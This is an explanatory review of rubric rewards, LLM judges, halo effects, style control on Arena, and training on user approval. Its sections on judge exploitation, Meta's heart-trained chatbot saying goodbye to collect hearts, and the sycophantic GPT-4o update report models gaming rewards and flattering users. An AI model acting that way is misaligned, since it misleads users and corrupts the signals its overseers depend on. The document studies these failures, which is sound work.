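In the main HealthBench comparison, GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and testing, so some of the reported gain (up to 31% over a rating without a rubric) may come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The 7% gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, is smaller but harder to explain that way.

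### Autorubric's training run

Rao and Callison-Burch tried something similar on requests with explicit instructions. They used 402 prompts from AdvancedIF, a test of following complex instructions, in which experts had written an average of 7.44 yes-or-no criteria per prompt. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 321 of the prompts and kept the other 81 for validation. Gemini 3 Flash supplied the rewards, at a total cost of about $12.

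The average validation score rose from 0.756 to 0.795. The number of answers with full marks rose from 21 to 30 out of 81, and answers became a third shorter, falling from 1,097 to 733 tokens (words or pieces of words). Style, phrasing and format improved most, while answers still missed some criteria about content and facts. This breakdown is approximate because the researchers sorted criteria into categories by keyword and used only a few groups of answers at each point.

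The pattern is still plausible, because a model can learn to use bullet points from any example but can't easily learn a fact through rewards if it never produces that fact. In another experiment, Rao and Callison-Burch used rubric feedback to improve the instructions given to a small model that reviewed scientific papers. The model's score rose from 0.47 to 0.85, but it still made up details in 40% to 60% of its reviews, despite a penalty for doing so.

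The validation gain is less certain than it looks because the researchers used the same 81 prompts to choose the best of ten checkpoints, step 25, and to measure its score. By step 45 the score had fallen to 0.629, well below where it started. When they generated new answers and had a second judge, GPT-5.4-mini, score them, the gain shrank to 0.023, which chance could easily explain, and the number of answers with full marks rose only from 25 to 26. A developer who copies this method should keep a third set of prompts for the final measurement.

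### Weighting criteria by what they reveal

A weighted sum treats a criterion that nearly every answer passes just like one that separates good answers from bad ones. Exam designers have dealt with this for decades using item response theory, which estimates a student's ability from which questions they got right. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, apply it to rubrics. Each criterion has a difficulty and a discrimination, which is how sharply it separates better answers from worse ones:

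probability of passing = Φ(discrimination × (quality − difficulty))

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when quality matches difficulty. For a criterion with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, an answer of quality 1 passes 84% of the time and an answer of quality −1 passes 16% of the time. Raising the discrimination to 2 changes these figures to 98% and 2%.

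The method then assumes that the quality of answers follows a bell curve, with most answers close to average, and sets the reward to the quality that best explains an answer's passes and failures. Suppose a rubric has two criteria of difficulty 0, with discriminations of 2 and 0.5, and the bell curve has a standard deviation of 1. An answer that passes only the criterion with discrimination 2 gets a reward of about 0.36, and one that passes only the other gets about −0.36. A sum with equal weights would give both answers the same score.

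A separate network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from its wording, and updates its predictions as training produces new verdicts. With Qwen3.5-4B, the trained model satisfied 1.7 percentage points more criteria than one trained on the weighted sum, and 2.8 to 5.6 points more of the hard ones in medicine and science. The same estimates can be used to pick the most informative criteria, and judging only half of the criteria gave results within 0.1 points of judging them all and using the weighted sum. Each result comes from a single training run, so the 1.7-point gain may be partly due to chance, but halving the number of judgments clearly reduces the grading work.

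All of this assumes that every criterion reflects one underlying quality. Better answers must be more likely to pass each criterion, and among answers of equal quality, passing one criterion must not make passing another more or less likely. These assumptions are reasonable for a chemistry exam but doubtful for accuracy and tone, since each of the two answers about trains passes the criterion the other fails, and neither is simply better.

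Suppose a chatbot's warm answers are true no more often than its plain ones. Answers that pass on tone will tend to pass on follow-up too, but they will be no more likely to pass on facts. The method could then treat warmth, which tone and follow-up share, as quality and give facts a low discrimination. Facts would count least in the reward, although the developer had given them the most weight. If warmer answers were less accurate, the model couldn't represent this, because it requires every discrimination to be positive. Even when scores for accuracy and tone rise together, the reason may be that the judge's overall impression affects both.

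The assumption seems to hold only partly even for the study's own rubrics, which mostly concern medicine and science. Yazdani and colleagues hid one verdict at a time and predicted it from the answer's other verdicts. Given one answer that passed the hidden criterion and one that failed, the method correctly picked the passing answer 65.8% of the time, versus 50% for guessing. Setting every discrimination to 1 did just as well on this test. A developer could use the method separately for accuracy and for tone, then combine the two with a gate.

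### How a model exploits a lenient judge

Mahmoud and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested how much of a rise in rubric score reflects better answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions, each with its own rubric. They ran the training twice in each subject, once with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which never supplied rewards, checked answers to 300 test questions after every 25 steps.

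The main measure looks only at criteria that the training judge has newly credited since the last check:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject / weight of all new credits

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Between 15% and 21%, no upward trend | Between 19% and 28%, no upward trend |

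By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, nearly two-thirds of the newly earned credit was for criteria that the whole panel thought the answers hadn't met. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise. A small error rate in the judge was enough to cause this, because training concentrated on the passes that the panel disagreed with, which made up only about 10% of the judge's verdicts on the untrained model's medical answers.

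The panel isn't a perfect reference. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with human experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of its "exploited" credits may be the panel's mistakes. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the experts less well, and a separate test supports the panel's result for that model. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B ended at 0.316.

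The wrongly awarded credits fell into three types of similar size. The examples here use the traveller's request:

| Type | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only part of the criterion is met | 36.0% | Gives the train and its arrival time | Gives the train |
| The judge fills in something unstated | 34.6% | States that no train arrives by nine | "Sunday services are limited." |
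| The answer only resembles what was asked | 29.4% | Uses the Sunday timetable | Uses the Saturday timetable |

Splitting any criterion that contains an "and" should reduce errors of the first type, and a stronger judge reduces errors of every type. GPT-OSS-120B wrongly gave credit about a seventh as many times as GPT-4o-mini, though its errors were divided among the types in much the same proportions.

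A developer who can't afford a stronger judge still needs to know when to stop training. The training score is no guide, since it was still rising near the end of every run. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no judge. The model writes answers with the rubric, and the developer measures the probability the same model assigns to those answers without it. While the model is really learning, this probability moves closer to the probability with the rubric. In all four runs, the two probabilities were closest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked.

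### When the rubric leaves something out

Better judging doesn't help if the rubric itself is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the stronger judge and had the panel compare it with the untrained model in two ways. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. These are the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7:

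| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubrics probably caused this, because about 90.2% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6% was for avoiding something, such as a false claim. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. In Autorubric's run, the chosen model wrote shorter answers, perhaps because criteria about following instructions give less reason to add facts.

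The rise in errors seems to come mostly from the extra length. For the same question, versions that met more of the "include something" criteria made more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. As with GPT-5.5, some users may want the extra claims, but in medicine a false claim can be dangerous.

The panel's instructions may have exaggerated the decline. The instructions for judging without the rubric required the panel to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer with none. These instructions are sensible, but they penalize the kind of answer the training produced. With the physicians' HealthBench rubrics, which put 22.5% of their weight on things to avoid, the panel's judgments with and without the rubric disagreed less. The same experiment also can't show that the balance of weights caused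 the decline, since nobody retrained the model with different weights.

Adding criteria for false claims and padding helps only if the judge can apply them. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, Gemini 3 Flash recognised only two of 14 overlong answers as too long.

The effect of a new criterion also depends on how it is scored. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvoRS* that an answer with made-up statistics can keep a high score after a developer adds a criterion about evidence. In the train example, adding a criterion worth 1 point for supported claims would give the false answer 7 out of 11, the same as the true one. Deducting 5 points for an invented train would give the false answer 2 out of 10. Li and colleagues warn that deductions can also be too harsh.

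Their own system revises the rewards every five training steps. A language model reads recent answers and their scores, looks for a failure, and proposes changes to the criteria, the scoring method or the way scores combine, for example by adding a gate. The system tries each proposal on the same stored answers and adopts it only if it corrects the failure without disturbing the scores of good answers. The trained model scored 2.1 points higher than the original on a writing test and 4.8 points higher on a role-play test. Revising the rewards during training could catch unforeseen problems, such as answers tripling in length, but only if the model proposing the changes identifies them as problems.

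### Credit for things that aren't there

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) looked more closely at judges that assume something an answer doesn't state. In their example, a patient with a stent asks how often to have check-ups and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric requires the chatbot to ask where the patient lives. The chatbot only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives it credit for asking.

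To see how common this is, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a particular criterion during training. GPT-5.5 made two edited copies of each. One lacked everything the criterion asked for, and the other lacked only general statements that had nothing to do with it. Two judges then scored the copies:

| Judge | Kept the credit without the required content | Kept the credit without the general statements |
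|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

The figures in the first column should be close to zero. GPT-5.5 may have left some of the required content in, but incomplete edits would have to be very common to explain figures this high. The judges seem to respond largely to whether an answer sounds as if it meets the criterion.

Wrongly giving an answer credit on one criterion can reverse the effect of training on that answer. Suppose four answers have rewards of 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, and the first reward includes 0.2 for something the answer never said. That reward is above the average of 0.625, so training makes the answer more likely. Without the mistaken credit, its reward would be 0.5, below the new average of 0.575, and training would make it less likely.

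Fan and Yoon's remedy is to ask the judge for three scores between 0 and 1 on each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest of the three counts. A second check rates how well the evidence supports the answer as a whole, and the reward can't exceed that rating:

reward = min(rubric score, support) × (1 + quality) / 2

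Here quality is the lowest of the scores for relevance, coherence and concision, so a padded answer can lose up to half its reward.

The cap on support works as a softer gate. If the judge rates the support for the invented 7:12 at 0.2, the warm false answer falls from 0.7 to 0.2, while the true one stays at 0.6 (assuming full marks for quality). If the judge wrongly rates the true answer's support at 0.5, its reward falls only to 0.5, whereas a strict gate would have set it to zero.

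For most of their tests, Fan and Yoon added a check that doesn't rely on the judge's opinion. A small model reads only the chatbot's answer and takes a multiple-choice quiz on the facts the answer should contain. For the traveller, one question might be when the first Sunday train arrives. A vague reply about Sunday services doesn't give the small model enough information to answer, however helpful the reply sounds.

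During training, the full method also adjusts the criteria's weights and rewrites unclear criteria, for instance changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". It beat ordinary GRPO with a fixed rubric in all 21 comparisons, by 6 to 20 percentage points on a test with definite answers and by 1 to 6 points elsewhere. Removing the evidence checks cut a Qwen3-4B model's 2.5-point gain on the hardest HealthBench questions by 1.2 points.

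Each of these results comes from one training run. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, scored slightly higher than the full method on those HealthBench questions, at 13.28 compared with 13.02, without any of the new checks. When Fan and Yoon trained the original model again with the final rewritten rubric, it scored 9.04, below ordinary GRPO's 10.56. A rubric adapted to one model's mistakes late in training may therefore be a poor starting point for training the next model.

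## Why ratings of accuracy and quality rise with enjoyment

A rubric can score accuracy and quality separately, but answers that score high on one tend to score high on the other, and people tend to enjoy them more.

Part of the reason may be that people like accurate answers. Code that runs and a recipe that works are more satisfying, and most people would count accuracy as part of quality. If that is the whole explanation, the correlation isn't an error, and a developer who removed it would make the ratings worse. But this explanation applies only when people can tell that an answer is accurate, which the traveller going to Leeds couldn't do.

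Another possible cause is the halo effect, the tendency of an overall impression to influence ratings of separate qualities. A rater who likes an answer may assume its facts are right, and one who finds it irritating may mark down its grammar. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites research on this effect in human ratings, from 1920 and 1981, as a reason to have LLM judges score one criterion at a time.

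Finally, an answer's length, confidence or warmth can raise several scores directly. A rater may take a long answer to be complete and a confident one to be well informed, without forming the overall impression that produces a halo effect. Asking only about accuracy should weaken a halo effect, but a confident answer will still sound well informed.

### A model of shared appeal

A simple model shows how much trouble this can cause. Suppose every answer has a real accuracy A, a real quality Q in other respects, and an appeal E, which makes the answer more enjoyable but no more accurate and no better. The three vary independently, each with a variance of 1, and raters let some appeal into both scores:

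rated accuracy = A + kE

rated quality = Q + kE

The number k is the strength of that leak. The two ratings have only kE in common, so their covariance is k², and each has a variance of 1 + k². Dividing one by the other gives

correlation = k² / (1 + k²)

| k | Correlation between the two ratings | Correlation of rated accuracy with real accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
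| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.45 |

When k is 1, the ratings have a correlation of 0.5 even though accuracy and quality are unrelated. If one answer's accuracy rating is 2 points higher than another's, we should expect it to be only about 1 point more accurate, with the rest of the difference due to appeal. Hiring more raters reduces the effect of their random errors, but it doesn't remove the effect of appeal if they all find the same answers appealing.

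The trouble is that a correlation of 0.5 doesn't show that k is 1. Suppose instead that raters judge accuracy perfectly and that a good answer really does have to be accurate:

rated accuracy = A

rated quality = A + 1.73Q

The correlation is again 0.5, and neither rating contains any error. Someone with only the two columns of ratings can't tell these cases apart. They need an independent check of the facts, or an experiment that changes an answer's appeal.

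### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tried both, using models that are now long out of date. They first collected 900 texts, written by four models or by people, in response to requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowd raters checked each text for ten types of error:

- harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, and acting like a person or offering to do something a chatbot can't
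- repetition, refusing a reasonable request, ignoring the requested format, and irrelevance
- factual errors, misrepresenting the request, and self-contradiction.

A different group scored each text overall from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The team then estimated how much each type of error lowered this score. Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresenting the request lowered it much less, so a developer who saw only the overall score could easily overlook them. Four types had no measurable effect, but these were also the rarest.

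As an attention check, the team sometimes showed raters a model's answer to a different request. Raters marked these answers down for being obviously irrelevant. They also reported more factual errors and more self-contradiction in them, even though changing the request doesn't make an answer less true, and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. This looks a lot like a halo effect, although some raters may have confused "wrong for this request" with "untrue".

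For the second experiment, the team generated 1,500 answers with hidden instructions to be assertive, cautious, simple or complex, or with no such instruction. Separate groups of crowd raters judged overall quality, errors and tone. Hosking and colleagues also checked a sample of answers themselves, to estimate the real error rates. These are the shares of answers with a factual error, leaving out refusals:

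| Instruction to the model | According to crowd raters | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowd raters found more errors in the cautious answers than in the assertive ones, while the researchers found the opposite. Even if every error the raters reported was real, they caught at most about a tenth of the errors in the assertive answers and a little over half of those in the cautious ones. Complex language made little difference to how many factual errors the raters reported.

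The researchers' figures are uncertain. The percentages suggest that they checked only 50 to 60 answers of each kind, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be due to chance, and they knew what they were testing. The two kinds of answer also didn't contain the same facts, because the cautious ones tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. Still, the crowd would be right only if the assertive answers had less than a third as many errors as the cautious ones, and the researchers' checks give no evidence of that.

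Time pressure probably made things worse. Raters were supposed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, and they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers. Their median earnings of over £13 an hour imply that a typical rater spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven types of error. Raters with so little time have to decide quickly which claims look doubtful, and a confident tone makes a claim look less doubtful.

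Rated assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality. Assertiveness may raise quality ratings, but Hosking and colleagues point out that raters may also perceive a good answer as more assertive. Command 52B got its quality scores with less assertiveness than the other models, so the two ratings don't always rise together.

### How closely separate criteria correlate

More recent measurements come from essay marking, where researchers have long studied raters. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 LLM judges score 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on the exam's five criteria. The average correlation between a judge's scores on different criteria ranged from 0.48 to 0.79. For trained human raters scoring English essays, the range was 0.54 to 0.74.

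Students who argue well usually write well too, so real ability explains a good deal of these correlations, and Sunkavalli considers it the main cause. Under the shared-appeal model, a correlation of 0.79 would instead mean that k is about 1.9 and that the scores mostly reflect appeal.

He looked for a halo effect using a statistical model that predicts each score from the strength of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the criterion. If a judge's scores for one essay are all higher than predicted, or all lower, the differences between the actual and predicted scores are correlated. This correlation averaged 0.26 across the 12 judges.

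Whether that is worse than people do depends heavily on the method. Sunkavalli first compared the judges with human raters who had marked different essays on different criteria, and the judges seemed to show at least as much halo. He then had the judges score the same English essays on the same criteria as the people, and put everyone into one statistical model:

| Essay set | LLM judges, median | The two trained raters |
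|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

In this analysis, the human raters showed more halo. The same raters had scored between 0.00 and 0.26 in the earlier analysis. Sunkavalli considers the question open, and a single published halo figure can't show whether a judge is better or worse than a person.

His most useful result, which doesn't depend on that comparison, came from having six cheaper judges score the Portuguese essays again with a separate query for each criterion. The median leftover correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges' correlations fell. Since the judges and essays were the same, roughly half of the leftover correlation seems to have come from scoring the criteria together. The rest might come from style that affects several criteria, or from real links between skills that the statistical model didn't account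 for. Asking separately about accuracy, helpfulness and language, as Wu and Aji did with their three Elo ratings, should therefore reduce any halo effect in chatbot ratings without removing every shared influence.

There is also some evidence that LLM judges of chatbots don't prefer answers mainly for their substance. Feuer and colleagues found that judges' preferences didn't correlate with more concrete measures of how well models do what they should. If substance had been the main reason for those preferences, the two should have correlated at least loosely. The judges date from 2024, though, and newer ones are much better at noticing false content.

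### Style effects in reward models

A reward model trained on people's choices also learns any style effects in those choices. In 2026, Arena described a reward model trained on millions of its visitors' votes, which it uses to estimate a new chatbot's ranking before enough people have voted. For chatbots released after the training data ended, the estimated rankings correlated at above 0.98 with the rankings from live votes. This shows that the model predicts votes well, but not that the winning answers are accurate. If voters favour long answers, a model that predicts their votes this closely must favour long answers too.

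Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked at what reward models pick up besides quality. They trained the same small reward model on 25 overlapping samples from each of two public collections of human choices. Each pair of answers was in 20 of the samples and missing from the other five. The team could then compare how well the models predicted a choice they had trained on with how well they predicted the same choice when it was new to them:

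memorization = average probability of the right choice if trained on it − average probability if not

They then tested which features of the answers explained these results, including length, politeness, flattery and signs of emotion. In one collection, with answers from 21 chatbots, the strongest influence was which chatbot had written the answer. The reward models were not given the chatbots' names, so they must have detected the chatbots' styles. When a person had preferred a generally unpopular chatbot's answer to a popular one's, the reward models were much worse at predicting the choice, unless they had memorized it.

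The shortcut has some basis, because a chatbot that people usually prefer probably writes better answers on average. But it fails when a usually good chatbot gets something wrong in its usual polished style, and those are the cases where a reward model is most needed.

The models also relied too much on length and on whether an answer complied with the request when judging choices they hadn't seen. A larger reward model led to the same conclusions. Verhoeven and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which researchers replaced the reward model with a simple measure of surface features. The trained chatbot often performed almost as well, so in those cases the reward model can't have added much beyond what the simple measure provided.

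### Separating accuracy from appeal

The most direct test is to change the tone of an answer but keep its facts. Any resulting change in the accuracy rating is an error, because the answer is as accurate as before. If a warmer version of the answer about Leeds raises enjoyment by 1 point and rated accuracy by 0.6, then k is 0.6 in the shared-appeal model.

It is hard to change an answer's tone while keeping its facts fixed. "The first train arrives at 9:25" and "I think the first train arrives around 9:25" make slightly different claims, and a reader may be right to trust the second less. Hosking and colleagues' assertive and cautious answers differed in much more than tone. The test also can't show how much of the correlation in everyday ratings comes from tone, because everyday answers may vary far less in tone than the two versions do.

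A developer can also give different criteria to different raters. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, the raters who checked for errors also gave an overall score. In almost every case, their overall scores correlated more strongly with the errors than the scores of the group that hadn't looked for them. This may partly be an improvement, because people who look for errors notice more of them. But one person's impression can also affect both their error ratings and their overall score, and using separate groups prevents that.

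How much it helps depends on whether people enjoy the same answers. With k at 1, the correlation between rated accuracy and rated quality becomes:

| What makes an answer appealing | Same raters for both | Separate groups |
|---|---|---|
| Each rater's own taste | 0.50 | 0 |
| Half own taste, half shared by everyone | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| The same things for everyone | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If everyone trusts a confident voice, separate groups will all trust it separately.

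Checking facts against a source avoids the problem by replacing rated accuracy with a measure close to A itself. In the shared-appeal model, this measure has zero correlation with rated quality. If a correlation remains in real data, accurate answers do get better ratings, either because people appreciate accuracy or because the chatbots that know more also write better. This check is probably the best single test of whether the innocent explanation is right.

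A rubric that includes the official answer also makes judging easier. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), LLM judges graded exam answers with such a rubric. Small, cheap judges gave the same scores as the most expensive ones and didn't favour long answers. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges disagreed more.

But a letter of condolence has no official answer to grade against, as an exam does. A list of verified facts also doesn't show whether an answer was clear, kind or worth reading. A fact-check gate has the same limit, since it can only reject what someone can check.

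### Arena's style control

When nobody can check the facts or rewrite the answers, a developer can still try to subtract the effect of style from the votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains how Arena, which LMSYS ran at the time, began to do this. Arena estimates each chatbot's strength with the Bradley-Terry formula, and style control adds a term for the difference in style between the two answers:

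P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(strength of A − strength of B + γ × style difference)))

For length, the style difference starts as

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

so a 520-token answer counts as barely longer than a 500-token one (0.02), while a 40-token answer counts as much longer than a 20-token one (0.33). LMSYS then rescales these differences so that the effects of different features are comparable. It also counts headings, bold text and lists.

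The regression estimates γ and all the strengths together. It can separate them because the same two chatbots are compared many times with answers of varying lengths. The regression attributes a chatbot's advantage to length if it wins mostly when its answer is much longer and only half the time when the lengths are similar, and to strength if it wins just as often in both cases.

Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If these features were scaled in the usual way, in standard deviations, an answer that is one standard deviation longer wins 56% of the time against an equally strong chatbot, and an answer with one standard deviation more lists wins about 51% of the time.

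Suppose a chatbot beats a rival 60% of the time with answers that are typically one unit longer. Its log-odds of winning are ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. Subtracting 0.25 for length leaves 0.16, which corresponds to winning 54% of the time. On the Elo scale, its lead shrinks from 70 points to 27.

The rankings of August 2024 changed as follows (models can share a rank):

| Model | No style control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
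|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Style accounted for much of the ranking of two small models, Grok-2-mini and GPT-4o-mini. Claude 3 Opus lost votes to chatbots that gave longer or more heavily formatted answers.

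A model's rank after style control depends partly on which features the regression includes. Length has the largest coefficient, yet controlling for formatting alone moves Claude 3 Opus up eight places, while controlling for length alone moves it up only two. Long answers tend to contain more formatting, so when the regression leaves out length, the formatting coefficients include some of its effect, and the coefficient for lists rises from 0.031 to 0.111.

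Adjusting for length and formatting also leaves out most of what people mean by tone. In 2025, Arena began adjusting for the number of emojis and for tone, which a language model rated on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

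The 64% figure doesn't account for which chatbots wrote the cheerful answers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of cheerfulness. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena suspects this comes from requests such as "Roast me", where the user wants an insulting reply.

### When style is part of quality

The "Roast me" votes illustrate the main objection to style control, which is that style is often part of what makes an answer good. Someone cooking from a recipe is better off with numbered steps than with a paragraph, and a student may need the longer answer because it shows the working. LMSYS gives the similar example of a step-by-step explanation, which makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. If the longer of two answers about a medicine wins because it includes "unless you are pregnant", the regression may still attribute the win to length.

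Regressing out length can remove a fair amount of real quality. If length had a correlation of 0.5 with accuracy, removing everything that length predicts would remove a quarter of the real variation in accuracy. The regression uses only the number of tokens, so it can't separate padding from substance.

The effect of style also varies with the task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), style had different effects in conversations with web search, so in August 2025 the site returned to ordinary Bradley-Terry scores for its search ranking while it studied those effects. A correction for style that works for casual chat may be wrong for research questions.

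The method is easier to justify when a feature has nothing to do with quality. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from battles that it had inserted into ordinary one-to-one chats. In these battles, voters favoured the answer on the left, and they also favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias. An answer's position does not affect its quality, so correcting for it discards no information about quality. The company term is harder to justify, since a model that continues smoothly from the earlier replies may suit the conversation better.

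Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that controls for loading time as well as length and formatting. Loading time can't make an answer more accurate, so removing its effect makes sense for a ranking of what the answers contain. A company choosing a chatbot for its customers might want to keep that effect in the ranking.

Votes wouldn't measure accuracy even if they were perfectly corrected for style, because the correction wouldn't make voters check the facts. LMSYS describes its analysis as observational and said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. A trial that showed some voters a shortened or plainly formatted version of the same answer would measure how much style changes votes.

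## What happens when user approval becomes a training target

Arena can correct its votes for style after people cast them, without changing the chatbots. When a developer uses approval as a reward, the chatbot changes, sometimes in ways nobody thought to correct for. Meta and OpenAI have both tried training on approval from real users and published accounts of the results.

### Training Meta's chatbot on hearts

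Han and colleagues call Meta's method Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback. It has three steps:

1. Choose a reaction to learn from. The team chose hearts, which are rare but have a clear meaning.
2. Train a classifier to predict which messages will get a heart.
3. Use its prediction as a reward, alongside separate reward models for helpfulness and safety that learned from paid raters.

The classifier scores a message with a heart higher than one without 85% of the time. Its scores also closely tracked changes in hearts across earlier versions of the chatbot. But it sometimes gives a proper refusal too low a score, because people rarely leave a heart when a chatbot refuses their request. Filtering such cases out of the data hardly helped, so the team relied on the safety reward to compensate.

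They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 chatbot that differed only in the weight given to hearts. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four answers and learned from the best-scoring one, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so an answer to a "heart" prompt could apparently score well without being helpful.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
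|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts, live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The live test randomly assigned users to a version and covered at least a million prompts per version. A 28% rise means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000, so nearly all replies still got none. The moderate version's gain is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 19%, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts. The aggressive version's gain is much less doubtful, with an interval of 19% to 37%.

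The classifier had predicted rises of about 18% and 33%, both within those intervals. So it still predicted hearts reasonably well after becoming a training target, but there were problems in what it didn't measure.

Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages don't mean much because Bradley-Terry rewards have no natural zero. The score differences, 0.07 and 0.25, are easier to interpret. If the scores are on the usual scale, the reward model predicts that raters would prefer the baseline's answer to the moderate version's about 52% of the time and to the aggressive version's about 56%. These predictions cover a fixed set of prompts, and the paper reports no comparison by raters or users.

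### More hearts, fewer questions

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Reply length changed by at most 2%. Heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where a cheerful tone presumably matters more than in questions about tax.

Messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, and the trained chatbots learned to say goodbye. One answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and to have a wonderful day. The aggressive version repeatedly said goodbye to someone typing gibberish.

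The goodbyes are a clear case of reward hacking, but they can't explain many of the extra hearts. If a "bye" were still twice as likely to get a heart, raising its share of replies from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to total hearts. Most of the 28% increase must have come from something else, probably the tone.

Both trained versions also ended about half as many replies with a follow-up question as the baseline did. In one example, a user said their day was going badly. The baseline asked what was on their mind, while the version with the higher heart score said that tough times are temporary and offered a list of resources. The paper doesn't report conversation length, but a chatbot that asks fewer questions and says goodbye sooner probably has shorter conversations, so more approval doesn't have to mean longer ones.

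It also doesn't report whether the three versions brought people back. The only evidence on return visits is the earlier correlation, in which users whose heart ratio was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of returning. The aggressive version raised the heart rate by 0.028 percentage points, so even if hearts caused people to return, the odds would rise by only about 0.02%. The cheerful tone might attract or annoy people who never press a heart, but only a test that tracked return visits could measure that.

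### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

OpenAI had a more serious problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI said the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was only one of several changes in the update, along with changes involving memory and fresher data.

Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift. It also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI called this an "early assessment", so the episode doesn't show that thumbs data alone caused the problem.

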